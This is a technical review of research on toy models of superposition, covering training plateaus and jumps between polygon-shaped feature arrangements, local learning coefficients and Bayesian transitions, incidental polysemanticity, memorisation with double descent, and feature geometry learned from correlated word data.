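But reproducing the jumps does not test the conjecture. The published example was a single network, chosen because all its features ended in antipodal pairs. The paper doesn't report how often jumps occur or how much of the total fall in loss they explain, and it has no theory of when a feature should jump. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't give these questions "the detailed investigation they deserve". They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but considered the geometry and the training results "much more uncertain".

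A smooth loss curve could also come from many features growing gradually at the same time, with no jumps. The total loss looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter would need a separate curve for each feature to tell them apart. This is easy in the toy model. One could record D and the loss for every feature, mark the steps at which some D changes quickly, and add up how much of the fall in loss occurs at those steps. If the conjecture is right, most of the fall should occur there.

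A later study of larger toy models, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), found that a network without superposition learned its features in order of importance, while one with superposition learned all 1,024 in parallel. This makes it less plausible that many features form one at a time, although features learned in parallel could still each form in a jump.

The reverse of the conjecture doesn't hold either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that a sudden change in loss or accuracy doesn't imply that any single component changed abruptly.

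### Why gradient descent gets stuck between shapes

Features can jump only if the network first stays in one arrangement while a better one exists. The clearest evidence that networks do this comes from another experiment in the 2022 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues varied the data.

Toy Models of Superposition reports on networks trained to represent five equally important features (n = 5) in two dimensions (m = 2). If each feature is active with probability 0.05, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. The experiment then varied the probability of one feature and kept the other four fixed. When that feature was more common, the others moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they closed in. The pentagon stretched smoothly until the feature's probability fell to about 0.02, which made it about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. Below that, the best arrangement changed abruptly to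 one with the four common features in two antipodal pairs and the rare feature's direction at length zero.

The switch comes from a trade-off between representing five features imperfectly and representing four well. In the regular pentagon, with the lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues calculated, a feature adds about 0.016 to the loss each time it is active alone. With the two pairs, each of the four common features adds nothing when active alone, but the rare one adds 1/3 on average each time it is active. If inputs never had more than one active feature, the pairs would have the lower loss once the rare feature was about five times rarer than the others.

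Inputs with two active features make the switch happen earlier. Any two directions in a pentagon overlap, but in the arrangement with two pairs, four of the six possible combinations of two learned features are perpendicular and don't interfere.

The horizontal axis of a graph of this switch shows how rare the fifth feature is, not training time. Each point is a separate network, trained from scratch on its own data. No network in this experiment changed from a pentagon to two pairs during training. As with two features in one dimension, the switch happens where the loss curves of the two solutions cross.

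Many networks never reached the best solution for their data during training. Elhage and colleagues reported that gradient descent "has trouble moving between solutions associated with different geometries". Some runs ended as pentagons where two pairs would have been better, and others the reverse. By plotting these runs alongside the best ones, the researchers could follow each geometry's loss curve past the crossing, into the range where that geometry was no longer the best.

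A short calculation shows how a network can get stuck in the two pairs. Let the four common features be active with probability p and the rare one with probability q, and consider only inputs with one active feature. Now give the rare feature a short direction of length ε, pointing anywhere in the plane. This has two effects on the rare feature's output:

- Its own reconstruction improves, which lowers the expected error by about 2qε²/3.
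- It now also responds when its neighbours are active, which adds at least about pε²/3.

If q is less than p/2, the harm is greater than the benefit, so gradient descent shrinks the direction back to zero. The pentagon and the two pairs are equally good when q is about 0.4p, which is below this limit. The network would have to lengthen the rare feature's direction substantially before the loss improved, because a small increase in length makes the loss worse.

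Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, found a similar trap in the smallest possible model, with n = 2 and m = 1. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, he calculated the expected loss exactly, leaving out the biases. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two separate minima. In one, the features form an antipodal pair. In the other, which McGrath called the "confused feature" solution, both features have weights close to 1/√2 with the same sign, so the network outputs roughly the average of the two features for each one.

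Suppose that both features are equally important and active half the time. The antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1, has a loss of 0.083. The confused solution, with both weights at 1/√2, has a loss of 0.104. To move from the confused solution to the antipodal pair, one weight has to change sign and so pass through zero. When it is zero, the network outputs zero for that feature, and the loss is at least 0.167. Gradient descent with small steps never increases the loss, so a network whose loss drops below 0.167 while its weights have the same sign can't reach the antipodal pair.

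McGrath suggested that the same pattern in larger models could explain the energy level jumps, as solutions "hop between minima". But plain gradient descent with small steps can't hop over a barrier. Random batches or large steps might carry a network across. Alternatively, the arrangement it left may have been a saddle point rather than a true minimum, and training may have been slow to find the way down. In both cases, the loss curve would be flat and then drop.

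Some evidence suggests that not every imperfect arrangement is permanent. In another comment on the paper, two of its authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, noted that longer training seemed to give cleaner geometry, as did more "pressure", meaning more features competing for the same space. They had looked into this only briefly.

Networks often got stuck during training. So in a variant of the toy model with a second ReLU on the hidden layer, n = 10 and m = 5, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They also found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than those with three. One likely reason is that directions in a plane can change their order only by passing through each other, which causes heavy interference, while in three dimensions they can go around each other.

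## The 2023 theory of plateaus as regular polygons

The 2022 experiments showed that networks can stall in one arrangement of features and then jump to another, but they gave no list of the arrangements where this could happen. Chen and colleagues made one for a small toy model with n = 6 and m = 2. They derived an exact formula for the loss when features are very sparse, found points where its gradient is zero, and showed that training plateaus occur near these points. They then compared the jumps between plateaus with the Bayesian transitions that occur as the number of samples N grows.

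### One active feature at a time

Every input in this version has exactly one active feature. Each of the n features is equally likely to be the active one, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. This is the limit of the 2022 data as S approaches 1, with the all-zero inputs removed. All features are equally important. Since two features are never active together, an overlap between them increases the loss only when one active feature makes the other's output positive.

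The loss is therefore a sum over pairs of an active feature j and an output i. Suppose that output i has a bias b of zero or less, and write g for the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ. When feature j has value x, the ReLU passes on gx + b, which is positive only if x is greater than −b/g. Squaring this and integrating up to x = 1 gives the interference

(g + b)³ / 3g

if g is greater than −b, and zero otherwise. With a for |Wᵢ|², the same kind of integral gives the error in reconstructing feature i itself:

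[(1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a² + b³/a] / 3

This holds if a is greater than −b. Otherwise the output is always zero when feature i is active, and the error is 1/3, the average of x². The loss L is the sum of all these terms divided by n.

The rescaled loss H = 3nL is easier to work with, because a feature whose output is always zero adds exactly 1 to it. In the pentagon, with the lengths and biases given earlier, each feature adds 0.034 for its own reconstruction and 0.007 for each of its two neighbours, so the five features add 0.237 in total. If the network ignores the sixth feature, H is 1.237 and the loss is 1.237/18, or 0.0687, four fifths of which comes from the ignored feature.

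The network can do slightly better by giving the ignored feature a positive bias. The best constant output is the feature's average value, now 1/(2n), which lowers the feature's contribution to H from 1 to 1 − 3/(4n). For n = 6, the bias is 1/12 and the contribution is 0.875. Chen and colleagues mark each such bias with a plus sign, so the pentagon with a positive sixth bias is the 5⁺-gon, which has a loss of 0.0618.

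If the ignored feature has a negative bias and a very short direction, it is *dead*. Its output is zero on every input, and its direction is too short to affect the other outputs. Small changes to its bias or direction have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent never revives it.

### Polygons where the gradient vanishes

A *critical point* is a point where the gradient is zero, such as a minimum or a saddle. Gradient descent slows near critical points, as it does near the saddles of a linear network, and the loss curve flattens.

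The model has 18 parameters, but a regular polygon reduces the search to two unknowns. All k learned directions share one length and one bias, and the symmetry balances the forces on the angles. Setting the remaining two derivatives to zero gives two polynomial equations, which Chen and colleagues solved numerically:

| Polygon | Length of each direction | Bias | Contribution of its k features to H |
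|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 |
| Octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 |

The square consists of two antipodal pairs, so it reconstructs its four features perfectly. Polygons with more than five corners need even more negative biases and longer directions than the pentagon, for the same reasons.

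The last column shows how many features are worth learning. Learning one more feature removes its contribution of 1 from H but increases the contributions of the others. Going from five to six features lowers H by 0.37, and going from six to seven lowers it by 0.12. An eighth feature raises it by 0.02, so with eight features in two dimensions the heptagon has a lower loss than the octagon. The search found no solution with k = n for any n from 9 to 203 that isn't a multiple of four. For multiples of four, solutions seemed to continue.

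If k is less than n, the remaining features have zero length, and their biases are either negative or exactly 1/(2n). The square has extra variants in which a large negative bias silences the feature at one or more corners. Chen and colleagues mark each silenced corner with a minus sign. For example, the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon has three learned features, one silenced corner and two zero-length features with positive biases.

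For n = 6, the 2023 paper lists 18 families of critical points: the hexagon, two pentagons and 15 squares. It doesn't claim that the list is complete.

### The local learning coefficient

The 5⁺-gon and the hexagon have lower losses than the pentagon, but they leave less freedom in the weights. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures this freedom, and is smaller when there is more of it. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε goes to 0, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

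At the bottom of an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, because the width of the bowl at height ε is proportional to the square root of ε in every direction. Each direction in which the loss stays exactly flat lowers λ by 1/2. The hexagon has 18 parameters and only one flat direction, because rotating all the features together doesn't change the loss, so its λ is (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5. The pentagon can also be rotated, and its dead sixth feature adds three more flat directions, two for its column and one for its bias, so its λ is (18 − 4)/2 = 7. The 5⁺-gon doesn't have these three extra directions, because its sixth column must be zero and its sixth bias must be 1/12, so its λ is 8.5.

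Halving ε shrinks the volume around the pentagon by a factor of 128 and the volume around the hexagon by a factor of about 360.

This counting fails for the squares. The loss has a different formula when two neighbouring directions are slightly less than 90 degrees apart than when they are slightly more, so it has no single curvature at a square. With n = 4, Chen and colleagues got values of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the same square, depending on which side they approached it from. For the squares with n = 6, they had to rely on numerical estimates.

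### Why more data favours the hexagon

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight and bias. It then multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights and biases by exp(−N·L), where L is the loss on the N training samples. To compare the pentagon with the hexagon, one adds up the probability in the region around each.

Two things determine this total. The best weights in the region contribute a factor of exp(−N·L). Weights whose loss is much more than 1/N above the best contribute almost nothing, so the factor is multiplied by the volume of weights within about 1/N of the best, which is proportional to N^(−λ). The *free energy* is minus the logarithm of the total, or approximately

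N·L + λ·log N + c

Apart from c, which collects everything that does not grow with N, this is the earlier formula for comparing regions.

For the constants, Chen and colleagues kept only the effect of the prior, which is half the sum of the squared weights and biases. This is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, whose directions are longer and whose biases are larger. The three differences between hexagon and pentagon are then

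- loss: 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055
- λ: 8.5 − 7 = 1.5
- constant: 6.378 − 3.624 = 2.754

The free energies are equal when 0.02055·N = 1.5·log N + 2.754, which gives N = 601. Leaving out the constants would move the switch to about 445, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the prior dominates them.

| N | Free energy of the pentagon | Free energy of the hexagon | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
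| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 34 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | about even |
| 800 | 105.4 | 101.7 | 39 to 1 for the hexagon |

The formula is exact only as N goes to infinity, so Chen and colleagues checked it by sampling from the actual distribution. For each N, they drew ten datasets and ran six sampling chains on each, for a total of 3,000 samples per dataset. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six directions and by the number of positive biases. In these samples, the switch happened between N = 600 and N = 700.

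The agreement is good but has limits. At N = 1,000 the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon, which would leave one or two pentagons among 3,000 samples. The samples from one dataset still contained a small cluster of pentagons, so the real switch is probably more gradual than the formula predicts. The paper's probability model puts a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error, but the losses in the calculation leave it out. Including it would move the predicted switch to about N = 1,300, so the match depends on the sampler having left it out too.

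Below N = 400 the samples spread out so much that many no longer resembled any polygon, and the sorting became unreliable. At N = 4,000 most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, although the hexagon was far more probable.

The same method worked for smaller models. With n = 4, the square has zero loss and held most of the probability at every N. With n = 5, the theory and the samples both showed a switch from the square to the pentagon. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss than the plain square, but because of its higher λ, it was never the most probable arrangement in either the theory or the samples.

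### Plateaus and staircases in training

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of training experiments with n = 6 and m = 2, both on a fixed set of 1,000 samples.

In one set of runs, each network's weights started at a square plus a little random noise (standard deviation 0.01). The network then trained for 4,500 passes through the data with batches of 20 samples and a learning rate of 0.005. Chen and colleagues chose this start so that networks would pass through high-loss critical points early and the jumps would be easy to see. Even so, the paper's appendix shows only seven runs with a training transition, which it describes as all such runs from 30 random seeds.

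In the other set, 400 networks started from samples of the Bayesian distribution for N = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes. These starts were much more varied, but the loss curves still had plateaus at the loss values of the catalogued critical points.

To track λ during training, they used an estimator that Edmund Lau, one of the paper's lead authors, and colleagues had developed shortly before. It takes a few hundred noisy gradient steps that stay near the network's current weights, measures how far the average loss rises above the loss at those weights, and multiplies the rise by N/log N. When fewer nearby weights have low loss, the noise raises the loss more and the estimate is higher.

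The longest sequence of transitions went through four critical points:

| Critical point | Features learned | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻-gon | 3 | 0.153 | 4.1 (estimated) |
| 4⁺-gon | 4 | 0.104 | 5.8 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 |

λ rises when the loss falls, so the two curves look like mirrored staircases. In the step from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon, one direction appears while the other four lengthen and turn to make room for it. A crosscoder comparing checkpoints would have to detect both changes.

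The remaining sequences all ran between squares:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻⁻ to 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻ to 4

Each step in these sequences removes one plus sign because the network learns a feature that it had ignored with a positive bias. Dead features stay dead, as the loss formula predicts, because they get no gradient. A network that starts with one learned feature and two positive biases can therefore learn at most three features, and the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ run ended with three.

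Most of these networks finished with a loss far above the lowest. The hexagon is the best known solution and, with 1,000 samples, has nearly all the Bayesian probability, but no network moved to it from a pentagon.

Chen and colleagues' analysis of the two pentagons is consistent with a high-loss barrier between them and the hexagon. They showed that near each pentagon the loss is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, plus some flat directions. Both are therefore local minima, and small downhill steps can't lead from either to the hexagon. The 5-gon can still become a 5⁺-gon, because its flat region ends where the sixth bias reaches zero, and the loss falls from there until the bias is 1/12.

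### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed that the training transitions of neural networks have *Bayesian antecedents*. If a network jumps from one critical point to another during training, a Bayesian transition should occur between the same two points at some value of N. The hypothesis allows Bayesian transitions that never occur in training, so the lack of a step from pentagon to hexagon doesn't contradict it.

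The free energy turns this into a test. A training transition lowers the loss. If the constants are ignored, the two free energies then cross at some N only if λ rises, and the crossing is where

N / log N = (increase in λ) / (decrease in loss)

Chen and colleagues found no jumps to a solution with both lower loss and lower λ, which would have counted against the hypothesis. For most of the jumps they observed, the free energies crossed even when the researchers included the constants and the uncertainty in λ. For example, they estimated that the 4⁺-gon and the pentagon cross at about N = 380.

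The results were inconclusive for two transitions, from the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁺⁻⁻-gon and from the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon. The estimates of λ rise by only 0.2 and 0.07, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 0.9 for most of the points involved. If the estimates are taken at face value, the crossings are at roughly N = 23 and N = 14. An approximation for large N is of little use for datasets that small.

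The estimator is also less reliable at very degenerate solutions, where the loss is flat in many directions. The noisy steps can carry the weights to a different critical point with a lower loss. The loss then falls instead of rising, which makes the estimate negative, although a true λ can't be. Chen and colleagues couldn't know in advance which critical points a network would visit, so they used one setting for all the training plots, and some of the plotted values are negative.

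For the catalogue, they tuned the step size for each group of critical points and discarded runs that had escaped to a lower loss. The resulting estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the hexagon, against true values of 7, 8.5 and 8.5. These estimates separate simple solutions from complex ones, but they are too rough to detect a difference of 0.2.

The hypothesis also predicts little about what a network will do. Chen and colleagues count a Bayesian transition whenever two regions swap places in the ranking by free energy, even if a third region holds most of the probability. The pentagon and the 5⁺-gon swap places only at about N = 1,600, long after the hexagon has become the most probable region. Yet networks jumped between the two while training on 1,000 samples. So the N at which two solutions swap places doesn't indicate how many samples a network needs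 to jump between them, let alone how many training steps.

### Later tests

Lakkapragada (2025, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*) tested whether free energy predicts the timing of jumps. The idea came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps, estimated λ at 100 checkpoints, and compared the time between jumps with the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting jumps and downwards with a simpler one, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. The same comparison in networks learning modular addition, using the 168 of 500 runs that grokked, gave the expected slope but a weak fit.

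One reason for the weak results may be that the waiting time depends mainly on the barrier between two solutions, which the difference in their free energies doesn't measure. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved a formula for this waiting time in an idealized version of noisy training. Two separate sets of weights both have the lowest possible loss, and the easiest route between them crosses a single pass at height h. If ε is the strength of the noise and d is the number of weights, the logarithm of the average wait is approximately

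h/ε + (d/2 − λ)·log(1/ε)

plus smaller terms, where λ belongs to the solution that the network is leaving. At low noise the barrier dominates. A lower λ also makes the wait longer, so simple solutions hold on to a network for longer than complex ones behind the same barrier. With ε = 0.001, lowering λ by 1.5 multiplies the wait by about 30,000, while raising the barrier by just 0.02 multiplies it by almost 500 million.

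The formula does not apply directly to the pentagon and the hexagon, because their losses differ. It also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of the noise from small batches. But it shows how a solution can have nearly all the Bayesian probability even though no realistic training run would reach it.

Evidence from other networks also suggests that Bayesian predictions match training only when networks don't get stuck. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge in attention networks. Its predictions agree with networks trained with Adam, but the training procedure first filters out runs that got stuck in poor minima. In the toy model, the same filter would remove most runs that ended at a square or a pentagon.

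*Almost Bayesian* (2025) argues for a closer connection. It models long training runs as diffusion through a porous material, with λ describing the pores, and reports experiments that support this picture. If it is right, λ affects how a network moves during training as well as which solutions are most probable, though even then λ only partly governs training.

The pattern of loss falling in steps as λ rises has also appeared outside the toy model. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a small grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. The network first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left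 region, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, the estimate of λ rose and the network's regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, fell sharply. They also cite earlier work that found rising λ at transitions in small transformers.

Like the toy model, these results test the hypothesis's prediction that λ rises when the loss or regret drops. Unlike Chen and colleagues' work on the pentagon and the hexagon, they don't use sampling to locate the matching Bayesian transitions. In every run of the grid experiment, the estimate of λ drifted downwards during the final stage while the network's behaviour stayed almost the same, which showed that λ can also change without a jump. Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship between Bayesian probability and the path of training as an open problem.

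## How starting weights, finite data and correlations change which features form

Most of the experiments so far gave the network fewer dimensions than features, plenty of data, and features that varied independently. Relaxing these conditions changes which features form. It can also make the final weights a misleading guide to how the features formed.

### Two features on one neuron by accident

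When features outnumber dimensions, some must share dimensions. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own, which they call *incidental polysemanticity*. Two features can, by chance, start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap.

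An earlier write-up by the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the experiment in detail. The network is the toy model without biases, with at least as many hidden neurons as features. Every input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss includes an *L1 penalty*, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. (This λ is unrelated to the local learning coefficient.)

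The penalty makes individual neurons matter, because the loss now changes when the hidden directions rotate. For a feature direction of length 1, the penalty is λ if the direction lies along a single neuron and λ√m if it spreads evenly over all m neurons.

Up to constant factors, the column for feature i changes at the rate

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

The (1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢ term stretches the column towards length 1. The sum pushes the column away from others that overlap with it positively. The λ sign(Wᵢ) term pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength.

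At the start, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. The stretching force on a weight is proportional to its size, but the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate, so weights above a threshold of λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow and weights below it shrink. Once the length of column Wᵢ has settled, the threshold is about equal to the sum of the column's squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is a kind of average of the remaining nonzero weights. Weights below this average keep shrinking to zero until only one is left.

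Suppose a feature has weights of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.47 on three neurons and none elsewhere. The threshold is 0.58, so the smallest weight shrinks while the other two grow. The gaps between the weights all widen by the same factor, so by the time the smallest reaches zero, the others are at 0.81 and 0.59. The threshold has now risen to 0.72, so the weight of 0.59 shrinks too, and the largest weight grows to 1.

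The penalty strength λ determines how long this competition lasts. The theory predicts that the number of neurons still competing falls as 1/(λt)² and reaches one at about t = 1/λ. With λ = 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 neurons, roughly 100 would remain after 10,000 units of time.

Interference hardly affects the early competition for neurons, because random directions in a large space barely overlap. It starts to matter when two features each have only a few neurons left and share one of them. If their weights on that neuron have opposite signs, the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes it, and both features can stay. If the signs are the same, each feature shrinks the other's weight, and one or both stop competing for that neuron.

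With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of having its largest weights on the same neuron, and the signs are opposite half the time, so about n²/4m neurons should be shared. The group tested this with n = 256 and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The count fell in proportion to 1/m as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate too. The formula gives 64 shared neurons when m = 256 and about 4 when m = 4,096. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

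A researcher who saw only the final weights would probably conclude that the layer had too few neurons for its features. Both features on a shared neuron have D = 1/2, just like an antipodal pair in a network with more features than neurons. They would also pass the test for superposition that Shi and colleagues use, because their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover both. When m = n in the toy model, every shared neuron leaves another one empty, which shows that the sharing was unnecessary. Nobody knows n for a language model, so this check isn't available there. The write-up leaves open whether accidental sharing can be distinguished from necessary sharing using the final weights alone.

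The remedy for a shared neuron depends on why it is shared. Adding neurons until there are as many as features removes the need to share, but removing accidental sharing this way takes closer to the square of the number of features. The group suggested, but did not test, splitting a shared neuron instead. This involves copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

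A reader of the write-up objected that the result depends on features never being active at the same time, and predicted that accidental sharing would mostly disappear if features were sometimes active together. The group agreed that the assumption matters, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

A small calculation suggests that both sides could be right. Suppose that each feature is active independently with probability p, and that one feature of a pair tilts by a small angle φ towards an empty neuron. The expected error falls by about 2p²φ², because the two features no longer cancel completely when both are active, but the penalty rises by about λpφ. The penalty's rise is larger for small enough tilts, so gradient descent reverses them. The pair separates only if something pushes the tilt past about λ/(4p) radians. With λ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.14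 degrees for features with p = 0.1, and noise from small batches could easily push a direction that far. For features with p = 0.002, it is more than 6 degrees, so rare features could remain paired while common ones separate.

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can produce the same race as an L1 penalty. This makes the result more relevant to language models, which are rarely trained with an L1 penalty. The kind of noise must matter, though, because equal Gaussian noise on every neuron of a linear hidden layer has the same distribution after any rotation, so it can't favour single neurons.

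Starting biases can also change the outcome. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared two ways of getting neurons that respond to one feature each: adding an L1 penalty, or starting training with a negative average bias and no penalty. The negative bias gave results comparable to the best penalty, with a lower loss. The penalty changes which solutions have the lowest loss, while the starting bias only changes which solution training reaches. When Marius Hobbhahn reproduced some of the 2022 toy models for *More findings on memorization and double descent*, the results looked significantly different if the biases did not start at zero.

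### Training examples in place of features

Elhage and colleagues drew new random inputs throughout training, so their networks had unlimited data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the same model on fixed datasets of different sizes N. It used n = 10,000 features, m = 2 and S = 0.999, so about ten features were active in each sample, and rescaled every input to length 1. Each network trained for 50,000 steps on the full dataset.

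When the number of training samples, N, is small, the columns of W are scattered with no visible structure, but the hidden activations of the training samples form a regular polygon with N corners. The network has given a direction to each training sample rather than to each feature. Henighan and colleagues extended feature dimensionality to samples by replacing the feature directions in the formula for D with the samples' hidden activations. In small datasets, each sample's share of the two hidden dimensions was 2/N, as expected for such a polygon.

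This works because samples are even sparser than features. Two samples with ten active features each, out of 10,000, share 0.01 features on average, so they are nearly perpendicular. Only one sample is present at a time during training, so the N training samples act like N features that never occur together.

The polygon can also have far more corners than Chen and colleagues' heptagon, because every sample has length 1 and the bias can be exactly right for it. The network can reproduce N perpendicular samples perfectly if their activations have a length R with

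R² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/N))

The bias then cancels the overlap between neighbouring corners. R is 1.2 for 5 samples, 6.8 for 30 and 22.5 for 100, so it grows roughly in proportion to N. Henighan and colleagues note that the model could memorise any number of perpendicular samples this way if its numbers had unlimited precision. But in practice, the lengths in their trained networks peaked at around N = 30 and fell at larger N. They trained with *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step and so works against long directions.

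When N is about 5,000 or more, five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the rest. Each of the five gets somewhat less than 2/5 of a dimension, probably because the small columns for the other 9,995 features add up in the denominator of D.

Between these two regimes, the network's loss on new samples rises before it falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four datasets for each N so that the result would not depend on a single dataset. The loss in the middle was about 1.01, which is worse than the loss of exactly 1 that a network gets by always outputting zeros on inputs of length 1. Learning five features out of 10,000 can improve on that baseline by only about 0.05 percent, so the pentagon is hard to detect from the total loss even after it has formed.

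Adam Jermyn reproduced the three regimes but not the exact numbers. In Jermyn's networks the pentagon appeared at N = 20,000 instead of 5,000, and the loss in the middle region went as high as 5,000. Neither side could find the cause of the differences. Double descent itself seems robust, since Hobbhahn also saw it in networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer and in networks trained with the loss used for predicting words in language models.

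Jermyn also tested two explanations for where the pentagon appears. The first was that weight decay penalises memorising many samples too heavily, but changing the weight decay did not change where the pentagon appeared. The second was better supported. It was that each feature must appear several times, alongside different features, before the network can separate it from the samples containing it. Across very different sparsities, networks with m = 2 learned true features once each feature had appeared about ten times, or N(1−S) ≈ 10. *More findings on memorization and double descent* reports a result that fits this rule, since with S = 0.99 and 1,000 features the change came ten times earlier. With more hidden dimensions, the curves for different sparsities lined up less well, so the rule is probably incomplete.

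Real datasets contain duplicates, which let a network store memorised samples alongside true features. When Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 samples, one of which appeared five times, it learned that sample and four true features, with the sample taking the place of a fifth. When more than five samples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no true features.

A rough count gives the number of repeats needed for memorisation. Learning a feature helps on the N(1−S) samples that contain it. Memorising a sample that appears R times helps on all R copies, each containing about n(1−S) features. Memorising should therefore help more than learning a feature when R exceeds N/n, up to a constant. In the experiments with larger datasets, the boundary was at about 0.4·N/n.

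A researcher looking only at W could easily misread these networks. In a small-N network, W looks as if training had barely organised it, although the network solves its training set exactly. A sample stored beside four features would probably appear in W as about ten shorter columns pointing the same way, because all the sample's active features share its direction. These features look related but may have nothing in common except one repeated sample. Checking the training data can correct the mistake. Chris Olah proposed a measure, based on D for samples, of how far a network has memorised a given sample, and *More findings on maximal data dimension* reports that it behaves as predicted in the double descent setting.

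These comparisons are all between separate networks trained on different datasets, so they don't show a training transition or a Bayesian transition, or imply that one network memorises first and learns features later. In Jermyn's runs at N = 10,000, some networks briefly learned true features but had lost them by the end of training. Others memorised a repeated sample and then dropped it. The final weights of these networks contain no sign of what they had learned and lost.

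### Words that occur together

Many features in real data are correlated. Elhage and colleagues found a rough order in how the toy model represents them. If there is room, it gives correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room, it places their directions close together, and with still less, it merges the features and represents only their principal component. Features that tend to exclude each other end up in opposite directions.

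In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the synthetic correlations with those of real text while keeping a known list of features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the". Each word was a feature, with value 1 if it appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. They trained the toy model on about 1.6 million such blocks. Word frequencies are very uneven, and experiments with larger toy models study that unevenness separately, using power-law frequencies.

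With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the resulting directions formed clusters by subject, such as sports or the sciences, rather than the small separate polytopes of the 2022 paper. The science cluster had smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, which reflects correlations in the text, where January appears with February more often than with August. The clusters and circles also appeared with a second text collection and in a small transformer.

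These arrangements work because interference can help when features are correlated. For example, when twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, the best linear solution gives every column a squared length of 1/6. A month that is active alone produces an output of 0.17 before any bias. If the months before and after it are also active, each adds 0.14, which raises the output to 0.46. If all twelve are active, their contributions cancel.

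Prieto and colleagues found that how well the network reconstructs a word can depend on the words around it. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it. In real text, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, because words that often accompany "Beatles" pushed its output up. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test samples containing "Beatles". When "Beatles" was absent, the ReLU and a negative bias prevented those accompanying words from producing it.

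A linear readout explained 98 percent of the variance of the months, even though none of their directions were perpendicular. It explained half the variance for an antipodal pair of independent features. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least 50 percent of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

Tight bottlenecks and weight decay both favour helpful interference. Storing n features the usual way, with the ReLU removing interference, needs columns of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about n. Projecting the data onto its m strongest components needs a total of only m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, this reduces the total from about 10,000 to 200. In networks with 800 dimensions, the clusters faded without weight decay but returned when training included it.

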